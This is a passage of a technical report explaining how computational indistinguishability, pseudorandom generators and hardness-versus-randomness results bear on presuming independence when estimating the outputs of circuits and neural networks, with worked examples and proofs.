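# Computational pseudorandomness as a justification for presuming independence in neural networks

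## What it means to look independent to a limited observer

The presumption of independence is a rule of thumb for estimating averages. If we know nothing specific about how two random quantities X and Y are related, we assume that the mean of their product is the product of their means, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Number theorists and physicists routinely reason this way, usually without proof, and some researchers now apply the rule to the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies what limited computation can achieve, gives an exact account of when the rule is safe.

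Presuming independence can give the wrong answer even for a very small computation. Suppose the logic circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) receives three fair, independent coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each inner AND gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4. If we presume that the two inner gates are independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three flips are heads, which has probability 1/8. The estimate is half the true value because x2 feeds both inner gates. If the first gate outputs 1, then x2 was heads, so the second gate's output depends only on x3. The example comes from *Competing with sampling*, a progress report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies formal explanations of neural network behaviour.

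### Why anyone presumes independence

The rule has a good record on problems where no proof is known. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so if we treat the primality of x and x + 2 as independent, we expect about N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N. Some dependence is easy to spot. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely than average to be prime. The known corrections for such dependence raise the prediction by about 30 per cent, and the corrected prediction appears to agree with the counts, though nobody has proved it.

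For circuits, Christiano and colleagues describe the crudest version of the method. It gives every input bit probability 1/2 of being 1, then works through the gates to the output. An AND gate whose inputs have probabilities p and q gets pq, an OR gate gets 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and other gates are treated likewise. The work grows with the number of gates, whereas an exact calculation may have to run through all 2ⁿ settings of n input bits. In one of their examples, two AND gates that share an input feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The method estimates the probability that the XOR gate outputs 1 as 30/64, but the true probability is 2/8. The shared input makes this estimate too high, whereas it made the estimate for (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) too low, so no standard correction for shared inputs will repair the method.

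An alternative is to run the computation on N random inputs and average the outputs. The typical error of this sampling method shrinks like 1/√N regardless of how the computation works, and few methods do better for ordinary averages. But sampling is impractical for very rare events, which matter to ARC because it wants to estimate the probability that an AI model does something catastrophic. ARC gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about three million.

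But this saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If the first two always held together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher, and measuring each condition in separate runs would not reveal this.

### Tests and advantage

Quantities inside a computation are rarely strictly independent, since they all derive from the same inputs. Usually the most one can hope for is that their dependence makes no difference to the result one wants. In the 1980s, cryptographers developed a vocabulary for describing when a difference doesn't matter, because they wanted to know when the output of a deterministic procedure can be used in place of coin flips.

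Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the same finite set of outcomes. A *test*, or distinguisher, is a function D that takes one sample and returns a number between 0 and 1. An output of 1 can be read as a guess that the sample came from P. The *advantage* of D is the absolute difference between its average output on P and its average output on Q, |E_P[D] − E_Q[D]|. The advantage is 0 if D returns the same number for every sample, and 1 if D always returns 1 on samples from P and 0 on samples from Q.

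Given a class F of tests and a tolerance ε, the distributions P and Q are *indistinguishable for F with error ε* if no test in F has an advantage greater than ε. Theorists also say that P *fools* F, with Q understood as the ideal that P imitates. *Modulus Computational Entropy* (2013) gives the definition in this general form, with F any class of functions that take values between 0 and 1. F need not have anything to do with computing time. It could contain every function that reads at most two coordinates of the sample, every circuit with at most a thousand gates, or only one function.

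If F contains every function, the smallest ε that works is the *statistical distance* between P and Q, which is half the sum of |P(v) − Q(v)| over all outcomes v. *Pseudorandom Generators*, a set of lecture slides by Haitner (2011), states that this distance is the largest advantage any algorithm can reach. The best test returns 1 on exactly those outcomes that are more likely under P than under Q, but it may be very hard to compute. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) points out that statistical closeness holds even against algorithms with no computational limit, which makes it a demanding standard.

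Let A and B be the outputs of the two inner gates of the opening circuit. Both are 1 with probability 1/8, only A is 1 with probability 1/8, only B with probability 1/8, and neither with probability 5/8. In the *product of the marginals*, A and B each keep their own probability of being 1, which is 1/4, but are independent. The four probabilities are then 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16. Each differs from the true probability by 1/16, so the statistical distance is 1/8. The test "are A and B equal?" has an advantage of 1/8, the largest possible, because the answer is yes with probability 3/4 under the true distribution and 5/8 under the product. A test that uses only A has no advantage. The test "are both equal to 1?" is the last gate of the circuit, and its advantage is 1/16, which equals the error in the original estimate.

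### The asymptotic version

Cryptographers mostly work with a definition that has no fixed ε. In *Pseudorandom Generators*, Goldreich (2008) considers two infinite sequences of distributions, Xₙ and Yₙ, over strings whose length grows polynomially with n. They are *computationally indistinguishable* if every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm D has a *negligible* advantage, meaning that for every positive polynomial p, the advantage is below 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n. One reason for this threshold is that an event of negligible probability still has negligible probability after a polynomial number of repetitions, so an efficient algorithm cannot make it noticeable by repeated attempts. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) credits the notion to a 1984 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali.

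*Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* remarks that one could bound the tests by any computational resource, not just polynomial time. It also notes that two distributions that are statistically very close are trivially indistinguishable, and that the interesting pairs are statistically far apart but still indistinguishable. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, an efficient procedure can produce such pairs. The standard example pairs truly random strings with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string.

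According to *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions*, two properties of statistical distance also hold for its computational version. The first is the triangle inequality, which says that the gap between two distributions is at most the sum of their gaps to any third. The second is that efficient processing of the samples cannot make an indistinguishable pair of distributions distinguishable. So if the values halfway through a computation look independent to every efficient test, and the rest of the computation is efficient, its results will look the same to those tests as if the values had been independent.

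However, the asymptotic definition, taken literally, is of limited use for estimating one particular circuit or network. A trained network has one size, and a statement about "all sufficiently large n" doesn't constrain any individual n. The version with an explicit class F and ε gives an error bar.

### Independence of small groups

Tests that read only a few of the variables are simple enough to analyze without considering running time. Random variables X1, …, Xn are *k-wise independent* if every k of them are jointly independent, though larger groups may be dependent. For k = 2, the usual term is pairwise independent. Goldreich observes that generators of k-wise independent sequences perfectly fool every test that inspects only k positions, so such a test has an advantage of exactly 0.

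Variables of this kind can be far from independent as a whole. For example, suppose two elements s₀ and s₁ are chosen at random from a finite field (a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide), and the values s₀ + s₁α are listed for every element α of the field. Any two entries on the list are independent and uniformly random. But any two entries also determine s₀ and s₁, and therefore every other entry, so the whole list contains only as much randomness as two entries, however long it is.

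Pairwise independence is enough for some purposes. The variance of a sum depends only on the variances of its terms and their pairwise covariances, so the average of pairwise independent samples has the same variance as it would under full independence. Vadhan (2010), in *The Unified Theory of Pseudorandomness*, mentions k-wise independent samples as one of the substitutes that use less randomness than independent samples when estimating the average of a function over a huge domain. To be sure of getting the fourth moment of the same sum right, one would need 4-wise independence.

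### The proposition

Let X = (X1, …, Xn) be the quantities at some intermediate point of a computation, and let X* be a sample from the product of their marginals. The claim on which the use of pseudorandomness for estimation rests is this:

> If X and X* are indistinguishable for F with error ε, then presuming independence gives the mean of f(X) to within ε, for every function f in F.

*Proof.* Presuming independence gives the estimate E[f(X*)], whose error is |E[f(X)] − E[f(X*)]|. This error is also the advantage of f as a test, which is at most ε because f is in F.

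The proof is short because the proposition follows directly from the definition. So does the converse, since any f in F whose estimate is off by more than ε distinguishes X from X*. The estimates are therefore all accurate to within ε exactly when no function in F distinguishes the two. The proposition is useful because it offers another way to justify the estimates. Checking one directly requires the true mean of f(X), which took too much computation to find in the first place. An argument about what functions in F are able to do can establish indistinguishability for the whole class without computing any particular mean.

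Cryptographers call this hypothesis computational independence. *On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness* (2024) defines two random quantities as computationally independent when no efficient test can distinguish the pair from some pair that really is independent. It characterises this as indistinguishability from the product of the two quantities' own distributions. Two quantities can meet this condition even when one is a deterministic function of the other, if the function is hard enough to recognise.

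The proposition's error bound of ε assumes that the functions in F take values between 0 and 1. For an output that ranges over an interval of length R, the bound becomes Rε. A more serious limitation is that the bound is additive. An ε of 10⁻⁶ would be excellent for an ordinary average, but with it we couldn't tell whether a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻⁷. For ARC's rare events, ε has to be smaller than the probability in question, which is a much stronger requirement.

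A gate-by-gate estimate presumes independence again at every stage. Suppose an estimator goes through L layers, and at each one it pushes independent quantities through the layer and then replaces the resulting joint distribution with the product of its marginals. Each replacement shifts the final answer by the advantage of one test, which is the entire remaining computation. If that advantage is at most ε at every layer, the shifts add up to at most Lε. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. For the estimate to come with this guarantee, the class F must contain the remaining computation after each layer as a single test.

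### Three bits

The smallest example in which all pairwise checks pass but the estimate still fails has three variables. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let X3 = X1 XOR X2. The triples 000, 011, 101 and 110 each occur with probability 1/4, and the other four never occur. Each bit is fair, and each pair of bits takes its four possible values equally often, so every pair is independent and all three correlations are zero. The product of the marginals is instead the uniform distribution over all eight triples.

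Whether presuming independence does any harm depends on what happens to the bits next.

| Next computation | True mean | Mean if one presumes independence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 AND X2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X1 AND X2 AND X3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Majority of the three | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| X1 XOR X2 XOR X3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Because the bits are pairwise independent, presuming full independence gives exactly the right answer for any function of two of them. The AND of all three is never 1, because 111 never occurs, but the presumption gives this a probability of 1/8. The parity test in the last row has advantage 1/2, and no test does better, because the statistical distance between the two distributions is also 1/2.

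The missing information is in the third-order *cumulant*. Cumulants are statistics of joint dependence. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the higher-order ones measure dependence that the means and covariances miss. Here the covariances are all 0, and the third-order cumulant of the three bits is −1/8, which corrects the estimate for the triple AND from 1/8 to 0.

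The same problem arises with more variables. Take n bits of which the first n − 1 are independent and fair, and let the last be the XOR of all the others. Any n − 1 of these bits are jointly independent, which is the strongest k-wise independence possible short of full independence. The true mean of the AND of all n bits differs from the presumed 2⁻ⁿ by only 2⁻ⁿ, which hardly matters for most purposes (though it matters to someone who needs the *ratio* to be right, since the true value is either zero or double the estimate). But the parity of all n bits is always 0, while its presumed mean is 1/2, so the error is 1/2 at every n. An observer who can only take ANDs may therefore safely treat a hundred such bits as independent if an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is tolerable, but an observer who can take parities may not. Whether one may presume that quantities are independent is thus a meaningful question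 only once the next computation is specified.

### Layers and activations

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of neural network, repeats two operations. As *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) defines it, the network first multiplies a list of n input numbers by an n-by-n matrix of *weights*, so that each of the n results is a weighted sum of all the inputs. It then applies a fixed function to each result separately. The paper's default is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. One round of these two operations is a *layer*, each of its n positions is a *neuron*, and its outputs are its *activations*. The activations are the inputs to the next layer, and a final matrix multiplication after the last layer produces the network's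 output. Training adjusts the weights. The weights are fixed after training, so the activations are random only because the input is.

In the setting of Wu and colleagues, the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, so their joint distribution is exactly the product of their marginals. This is generally no longer true of the neurons after one layer, because every neuron in the layer takes the same n inputs. The opening circuit had a smaller overlap, with only one input reused in two gates.

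Pairwise independence of the activations would not be enough either. Suppose a single ReLU neuron adds up the three bits of the XOR example and subtracts 1. The sum of the XOR bits is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the mean activation is 3/4. If the bits were independent, it would be 5/8. One neuron can therefore distinguish these bits from independent ones with a substantial advantage, even though every pairwise correlation is zero. A deep network has many neurons, each with its own weights, and further layers that combine their outputs.

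There is some reason for optimism when the weights are random. Wu and colleagues note that the covariance between the signals reaching two different neurons is then typically of order 1/√n, so any two neurons in a wide layer are close to uncorrelated. Their method makes its estimates by tracking a limited number of cumulants. But their theorems cover only random weights, so they don't establish whether the activations of a trained network meet the proposition's standard. Training selects weights for what they accomplish in combination, and it shapes both the activations and the later layers, which serve as the test. To meet the standard, the activations at each layer would have to be indistinguishable from the product of their marginals for a class of tests that includes everything the remaining layers compute, with an ε smaller than the quantity being estimated.

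## How computational hardness produces apparent randomness

Justifying an estimate through indistinguishability requires showing that no test in the class F detects the dependence. Checking the tests one by one is impractical, because even the circuits with a thousand gates are far too numerous to list. Cryptographers and complexity theorists instead pick a problem that they believe no small circuit can solve, and prove that any test with a noticeable advantage can be converted into a small circuit that solves it. No such test exists if the problem is hard, but its hardness is usually a conjecture.

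### Pseudorandom generators

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that imitate n independent fair bits. In Vadhan's definition, which makes the error explicit, G is an (s, ε) generator if no circuit of size s can distinguish its output from n independent fair bits with an advantage greater than ε.

The output bits can't be independent. A k-bit seed has only 2ᵏ values, so at most 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible strings occur. The test that returns 1 on exactly those strings has an advantage of at least 1 − 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ, which is 1/2 even if G adds only one bit. An observer can compute this test for any generator by running the generator on every seed, so a generator is useful only against observers who lack the computing power to do so.

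How long G may run depends on its purpose. In cryptography, an attacker may have a much faster computer than the honest user who runs G, so G must run in a fixed polynomial time and fool every polynomial-time test, including tests that run longer than G. If G only has to replace the coin flips in a known algorithm, it can run longer than that algorithm. Vadhan notes that these slower generators exist under weaker assumptions.

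Goldreich warns that the random number generators in ordinary software have at best passed some ad hoc list of statistical tests, which doesn't show that they will pass a new one. The same warning applies when a researcher measures every pairwise correlation in a network layer and finds them all close to zero, because the three bits in the XOR example would also pass that check despite being dependent.

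### Predicting the next bit

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a string passes every efficient test for randomness if it passes the next-bit test, which uses an efficient algorithm to predict each bit from the bits before it. The course notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* therefore call the next-bit test universal.

Let Z = (Z1, …, Zn) be a random string of bits. Its next bit is *unpredictable* if, for every position i, no efficient algorithm that receives Z1, …, Zi−1 can guess Zi with probability noticeably above 1/2. A string with a predictable bit fails some test. If a predictor guesses Zi correctly with probability 1/2 + δ, we can run it on the first i − 1 bits of a sample and return 1 if its guess matches bit i. On fair coin flips the guess matches exactly half the time, so this test has advantage δ.

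The other direction uses the hybrid argument. Let the hybrid distribution Hᵢ take its first i bits from Z and fill the other n − i places with fair coin flips. H₀ then consists entirely of coin flips, and Hₙ is Z itself. Suppose a test D has advantage ε, and write pᵢ for the probability that D returns 1 on a sample from Hᵢ. We may assume that pₙ − p₀ = ε, since otherwise we can swap D's two outputs. This difference is a sum of n steps:

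ε = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)

At least one step, say pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, must be ε/n or more. The two hybrids in that step differ only at place i, where one has the real bit Zi and the other has a coin flip. D can therefore be used to predict Zi from Z1, …, Zi−1. The predictor keeps these earlier bits, fills place i with a coin flip b and the later places with more coin flips, and runs D on the result. If D returns 1, the predictor guesses that Zi equals b, and otherwise it guesses the opposite.

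To see how often the guess is right, let q be the probability that D returns 1 when place i holds the opposite of Zi. The coin b equals Zi half the time, so pᵢ₋₁ = (pᵢ + q)/2. The guess is right if b equals Zi and D returns 1, or if b differs from Zi and D returns 0, which happens with probability pᵢ/2 + (1 − q)/2. Substituting q = 2pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ gives 1/2 + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁), which is at least 1/2 + ε/n.

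In the three-bit XOR example, D can be the test that returns 1 when the parity is 0. The first two bits are independent and fair, so p₀, p₁ and p₂ are all 1/2, while p₃ is 1. The whole advantage of 1/2 arises at the last step, so the predictor guesses the third bit correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

But the advantage may also be spread evenly over all n steps, in which case each bit can be predicted with an advantage of only ε/n. So to guarantee an advantage below 10⁻⁶ for a string of 10,000 bits, one has to know that no bit can be predicted with an advantage of 10⁻¹⁰.

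The first half of the argument also works for quantities that aren't fair bits. Let Hᵢ take its first i activations from a real sample and draw each of the others independently from its own marginal distribution, so that H₀ is the product of the marginals. If a test detects dependence among n activations with advantage ε, then for some i it distinguishes the real Xᵢ from an independent redraw, given the activations before it, with advantage at least ε/n. One could therefore justify presuming that a layer's activations are independent of one another by showing that each looks independent of the earlier ones to within ε/n.

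Goldreich uses the same technique to show that repeated sampling doesn't help much in telling two distributions apart. If both distributions can be sampled efficiently, and a test using s samples has advantage δ, then some test using one sample has an advantage of at least δ/s. The new test puts its one sample at a random place in a list of s samples and generates the others itself, which is why both distributions must be efficient to sample.

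### Generators from one-way functions

Cryptographers obtain unpredictable bits from *one-way functions*. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm that is given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, because nobody knows how to factor the product efficiently on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because anyone can quickly check a proposed input by applying f to it.

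A one-way function may still reveal a lot about its input. As Goldreich points out, if f is one-way, then so is the function that maps (x, r) to (f(x), r), even though it reveals half of its input. To build a generator, one needs a *hard-core bit* of f, which is a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) with probability noticeably above 1/2.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that every one-way function has such a bit after a small modification. The modified function outputs f(x) together with a random subset of the positions of x, and the hidden bit is the XOR of the bits of x at those positions. If some algorithm guessed this XOR correctly for every subset, we could recover x one bit at a time. To find the bit at position i, we would run the algorithm on a random subset, then again with position i added (or removed, if it was already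 there). The two answers differ exactly when that bit is 1.

An algorithm that is right for 90 per cent of subsets gets both answers right at least 80 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over several random subsets recovers the bit. This method needs an accuracy above 3/4. For an algorithm only slightly better than chance, the standard proof works by guessing the XORs for a few random subsets and combining them to get the XORs for many more. The new subsets are only pairwise independent, but that is enough for a majority vote. In both cases, an algorithm that predicts the hidden bit can be used to invert f.

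Now suppose that f is also a permutation, meaning that it maps k-bit strings one-to-one onto k-bit strings. Then G(s) = f(s) followed by b(s) is a generator that adds one bit. The first k bits of its output are exactly uniform because f only rearranges the strings, and the last bit is unpredictable from them. To get more bits, one applies f repeatedly and outputs one hidden bit each time:

b(s), b(f(s)), b(f(f(s))), …

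This is the construction of Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Yao. We can see why it works by reading the output from right to left, since reversing a string doesn't affect whether efficient tests can distinguish it from random bits. In this order, the bits before b(x) are b(f(x)), b(f(f(x))) and so on. Anyone who has f(x) can compute those bits by applying f, so an efficient algorithm that predicted b(x) from them could be used to compute b(x) from f(x). This is infeasible because b is a hard-core bit. The next bit is therefore unpredictable, and by Yao's theorem the whole string is pseudorandom.

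Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby removed the requirement that f be a permutation. They proved that polynomial-time pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Goldreich gives a short proof that pseudorandom generators imply one-way functions. Let G stretch k bits to 2k bits, and define f(x, y) = G(x), where x and y have k bits each. An algorithm that inverted f would distinguish G's outputs from random strings, because it would find preimages for G's outputs, while at most one in 2ᵏ of all 2k-bit strings has a preimage.

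The other direction is much harder, and the construction Goldreich describes is very wasteful. Its guarantee for a k-bit seed depends on how hard f is to invert on inputs of only about k^(1/8) bits. Using the hardness of a function on 128-bit inputs would therefore require a seed of about 2⁵⁶ bits. Later constructions lose less, but the example shows that an existence theorem may imply little about objects of a realistic size.

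Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Micali extended the idea from strings to functions. A *pseudorandom function* takes a k-bit seed s and a k-bit argument x, and returns a k-bit value fₛ(x). An efficient tester can query the function at any arguments it chooses, but can't distinguish the answers from those of a truly random function, whose 2ᵏ values are all independent. The construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. The root of a binary tree holds s. At each node, the generator is applied to the node's string, and the left half of the output goes to the left child and the right half to the right child. This continues for k levels. The bits of x describe a path from the root to a leaf, and the string at that leaf is fₛ(x).

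The proof is again a hybrid argument, which replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time, filling in only those that the tester's queries reach. A 128-bit seed thus determines 2¹²⁸ values that look independent to a tester that can only query them. They no longer look independent to a tester that knows the seed, because it can easily compute any of the values itself.

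### The Nisan–Wigderson generator

Complexity theorists turned to generators to remove randomness from algorithms. Let A be a randomized algorithm that gives the right yes-or-no answer with probability at least 2/3. Once we fix its input, its answer depends only on its coin flips, so A is a test applied to those flips. If a generator fools this test with an advantage below 1/6, then more than half of the seeds make A give the right answer. We can therefore replace the coin flips with the generator's output, run A once for every seed, and take the majority answer.

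This takes 2ᵏ runs, so it is efficient only if the seed length k grows no faster than the logarithm of the running time. No cryptographic generator can have such a short seed, because a polynomial-time test could try every seed. But Goldreich observes that a generator for this purpose may as well take time exponential in k, because going through all the seeds takes that long anyway. The generator can then be slower than the tests it has to fool, so a test that runs it on every seed would take too long to be one of them.

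Nisan and Wigderson's *Hardness vs. Randomness* gives a construction of this kind that starts from any function f that is hard for the class of tests. The function takes m bits and returns one bit. The construction uses a *design*, which is a family of n sets S₁, …, Sₙ of m seed positions each, such that any two sets have few positions in common. Output bit i is the value of f on the seed bits at the positions in Sᵢ.

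A small design can be built from a seed of 25 bits arranged in a grid of five columns and five rows, each numbered 0 to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 5, so the five numbers form a field. Each polynomial p(x) = a + bx + cx² with coefficients in this field selects a set of five positions, the one in row p(x) of each column x. For example, p(x) = x² selects rows 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1, while p(x) = x selects rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so these two sets share the positions in columns 0 and 1. There are 125 such polynomials, because a, b and c can each take any of the five values. No two of their sets share more than two positions, because the difference of two distinct polynomials of degree at most 2 is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, which has at most two roots.

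If we apply a function f of five bits to each set, we get 125 output bits from 25 seed bits. If the sets didn't overlap, the same seed would give only five. Each seed bit affects up to 25 outputs. Each output shares two seed bits with 40 of the others, one seed bit with another 40, and none with the remaining 44.

The small design shows how the sets fit together, but it gives no real security, because a table of 32 entries computes any function of five bits. A more substantial design uses the field with 101 elements. Its seed has 101² = 10,201 bits, each set has 101 positions, and the polynomials of degree at most 3 give 101⁴ sets, or about 104 million. Any two sets share at most three positions.

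### How a successful test becomes a circuit

Suppose a small circuit T distinguishes the n output bits of the Nisan–Wigderson generator from fair coin flips with advantage ε. By the hybrid argument, for some position i, a circuit of about the same size predicts output bit i from the earlier output bits with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n. Bit i is f(x), where x is the m seed bits in Sᵢ.

The predictor's success rate is an average over all values of the seed, so some setting of the bits outside Sᵢ must give a success rate at least as high as that average. With those bits fixed, only x still varies. In the 25-bit design, those are 20 of the bits, and x is the other five.

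The predictor still needs the earlier output bits, and each is a value of the hard function f. But since most of the seed is now fixed, an earlier output j depends only on the bits of x that lie in both Sⱼ and Sᵢ. If the two sets share at most a positions, a table with 2ᵃ entries gives output j for every x. In the 25-bit design, each table has at most four entries, and the tables for all 124 other outputs have 284 entries in total.

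Joining these tables to the predictor produces a circuit that takes only x as input and agrees with f(x) on at least a fraction 1/2 + ε/n of inputs. Its size is roughly the size of T plus n × 2ᵃ. If no circuit of that size agrees with f that often, T can't exist.

With the field of 101 elements, the tables have about 830 million entries in total. So the generator is safe against T with ε = 0.1 if no circuit the size of the tables and T combined can beat a coin flip by about one part in a billion at computing f, a function of 101 bits. A counting argument shows that almost every function of 101 bits is hard enough, as long as T isn't vastly larger than the tables. But nobody has proved this for a specific function that one could use in practice.

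In the general pattern Vadhan describes, the proof gives a procedure that computes the hard function f using any successful test T and a limited amount of advice. The procedure works however T operates, so an observer who detects dependence among the output bits has most of what is needed to compute f.

Goldreich's version of the proof also implies that the tests still fail if they receive the seed. They then have all the information that determines the output bits, but they are too small to evaluate f. This differs from a pseudorandom function, whose seed is hidden from the observer.

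Goldreich describes the outputs as "computationally independent", meaning that knowing the value of f on some of the sets doesn't help one to approximate it on another. The circuit at the start of this report also applied one function, AND, to overlapping sets of inputs, but its dependence was easy to detect. Here the dependence is hard to detect because f is hard and the overlaps are small relative to m. The neurons in an MLP layer meet neither condition, since each computes an easy function and any two share all their inputs. The Nisan–Wigderson proof therefore gives no reason to treat their activations as independent, and a guarantee for them would need some other source of hardness.

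The required hardness has been proved for certain weak tests, such as small circuits of constant depth. Hatami and Hoza's *Paradigms for Unconditional Pseudorandom Generators* surveys generators that need no unproved assumption.

### From hard problems to P = BPP

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time. BPP contains those that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. If P = BPP, then deterministic algorithms can also solve every problem in BPP in polynomial time.

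The Nisan–Wigderson generator needs a function that small circuits can barely compute better than by guessing. A more natural assumption is that some function f is hard in the worst case, meaning only that every small circuit gets at least one input wrong. *Hardness amplification* turns a function of the second kind into one of the first. One method treats the complete list of values of f as a message and encodes it with an error-correcting code. If a small circuit could compute symbols of the encoded list correctly slightly more often than chance, a fast decoder with some advice could use that circuit to recover every value of f. So if f is hard in the worst case, small circuits can barely compute the encoded function better than by guessing.

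Impagliazzo and Wigderson, in *P = BPP if E requires exponential circuits* (1997), found a way to do this without making the seed too long. They began with Yao's XOR lemma, which states that XORing the answers to several independent random instances of a somewhat hard problem gives a result that is almost completely unpredictable. Choosing the instances independently requires many random bits. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed that full independence isn't necessary and gave a generator whose instances are dependent but still satisfy the lemma. Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan, in *Pseudorandom Generators without the XOR Lemma*, describe the full construction as an encoding by multivariate polynomials and two such derandomized XOR lemmas, followed by the Nisan–Wigderson generator.

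The theorem concerns E, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^(O(n)) on inputs of n bits:

> If some problem in E requires circuits of size at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some constant c > 0 and all but finitely many input lengths n, then P = BPP.

Goldreich also states a weaker result that needs a weaker assumption. If, for every polynomial, E contains a problem whose circuits must be larger than that polynomial, then deterministic algorithms can solve every problem in BPP in time 2^(n^δ), for every δ > 0. He objects to the common summary that randomness is useless under the strong assumption. The deterministic algorithm has to run the randomized one at least as many times as the randomized one takes steps, so the running time is at least squared. A deterministic procedure also can't replace randomness in cryptography, where people use it to keep secrets from each other.

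Shaltiel (2026), in *An Introduction to the Hardness vs. Randomness Paradigm*, contrasts the theorem with ordinary reductions. A reduction shows that the clique problem is hard by proving that an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for another hard problem. In the theorem, the hardness of one problem instead makes other problems easy. A generator built from a hard function produces strings that are hard to tell from random ones, and these strings make it easy to estimate an average without coin flips.

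The assumption remains unproven, and most researchers believe it for indirect reasons. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) recalls that John Gill, who first defined BPP, conjectured that P ≠ BPP, and that evidence for his view was growing before the work on hardness and randomness. According to the same paper, an overwhelming number of computer scientists now believe that P = BPP, though "through clenched teeth". They find it easier to believe that some problem in E needs enormous circuits than that randomness gives algorithms so much power.

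### Why the assumption is difficult to remove

Nisan and Wigderson showed that good generators against circuits are equivalent to lower bounds on circuit size, so no one can build a generator that fools circuits without proving that some problem is hard. The construction above gives one direction of the equivalence. For the other, take a generator G with a k-bit seed and consider the problem of deciding whether a string of k + 1 bits is the start of some output of G. An algorithm can solve this in time exponential in k by trying every seed, so the problem is in E. The answer is yes for at most half of all strings. A small circuit for the problem would therefore distinguish the output of G from random strings with an advantage of at least 1/2, so if G fools small circuits, no small circuit solves the problem.

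Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson proved in *In search of an easy witness* that an efficient deterministic method for solving promise-BPP problems would imply a circuit lower bound, even if the method used no pseudorandom generator. These problems include deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on most of its inputs or on few of them, where the circuit is guaranteed to do one or the other. If a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every such circuit, then NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions one can check in exponential time, contains a function with no polynomial-size circuits. Complexity theorists have been trying to prove this lower bound for decades.

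In *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds*, Kabanets and Impagliazzo reached a similar conclusion by studying the problem of deciding whether a circuit that adds and multiplies integers computes the zero polynomial. A randomized algorithm can evaluate the circuit at random points, since a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at such points. If a fast deterministic algorithm exists for this problem, then either NEXP contains a function without polynomial-size circuits, or no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits compute the permanent (defined like the determinant, but with a plus sign on every term). They also proved a partial converse. If the permanent requires arithmetic circuits of superpolynomial size, then a deterministic algorithm can solve the problem for arithmetic formulas in subexponential time.

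These converses imply that a fast deterministic method for estimating any circuit's probability of outputting 1 to within 1/10 would settle a major open problem, whether or not the method presumed independence. But they apply only to methods that work for *every* circuit. They don't rule out a proof that a particular network's activations fool a particular class of tests, or a method that succeeds on most of the networks people train.

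Almost all functions are hard, as with the functions of 101 bits, but researchers lack a fast deterministic way to find one. A randomized algorithm can find one without any unproved assumption if it may ask one question of an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any question in NP in one step. The function it needs takes only about log n bits of input, so its complete table of values has polynomial size. The algorithm picks a table at random, uses the oracle to verify that no small circuit approximates the function, and runs the Nisan–Wigderson generator with it. Goldreich and David Zuckerman used this idea to show that every problem in BPP has a zero-error randomized algorithm that uses an NP oracle. *Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace* (2025) adapts it to machines with very little free memory and a large second memory already full of data, which they may overwrite but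 must restore at the end. These machines can solve every problem in BPP with two rounds of questions to an NP oracle.

### Hardness on a single input

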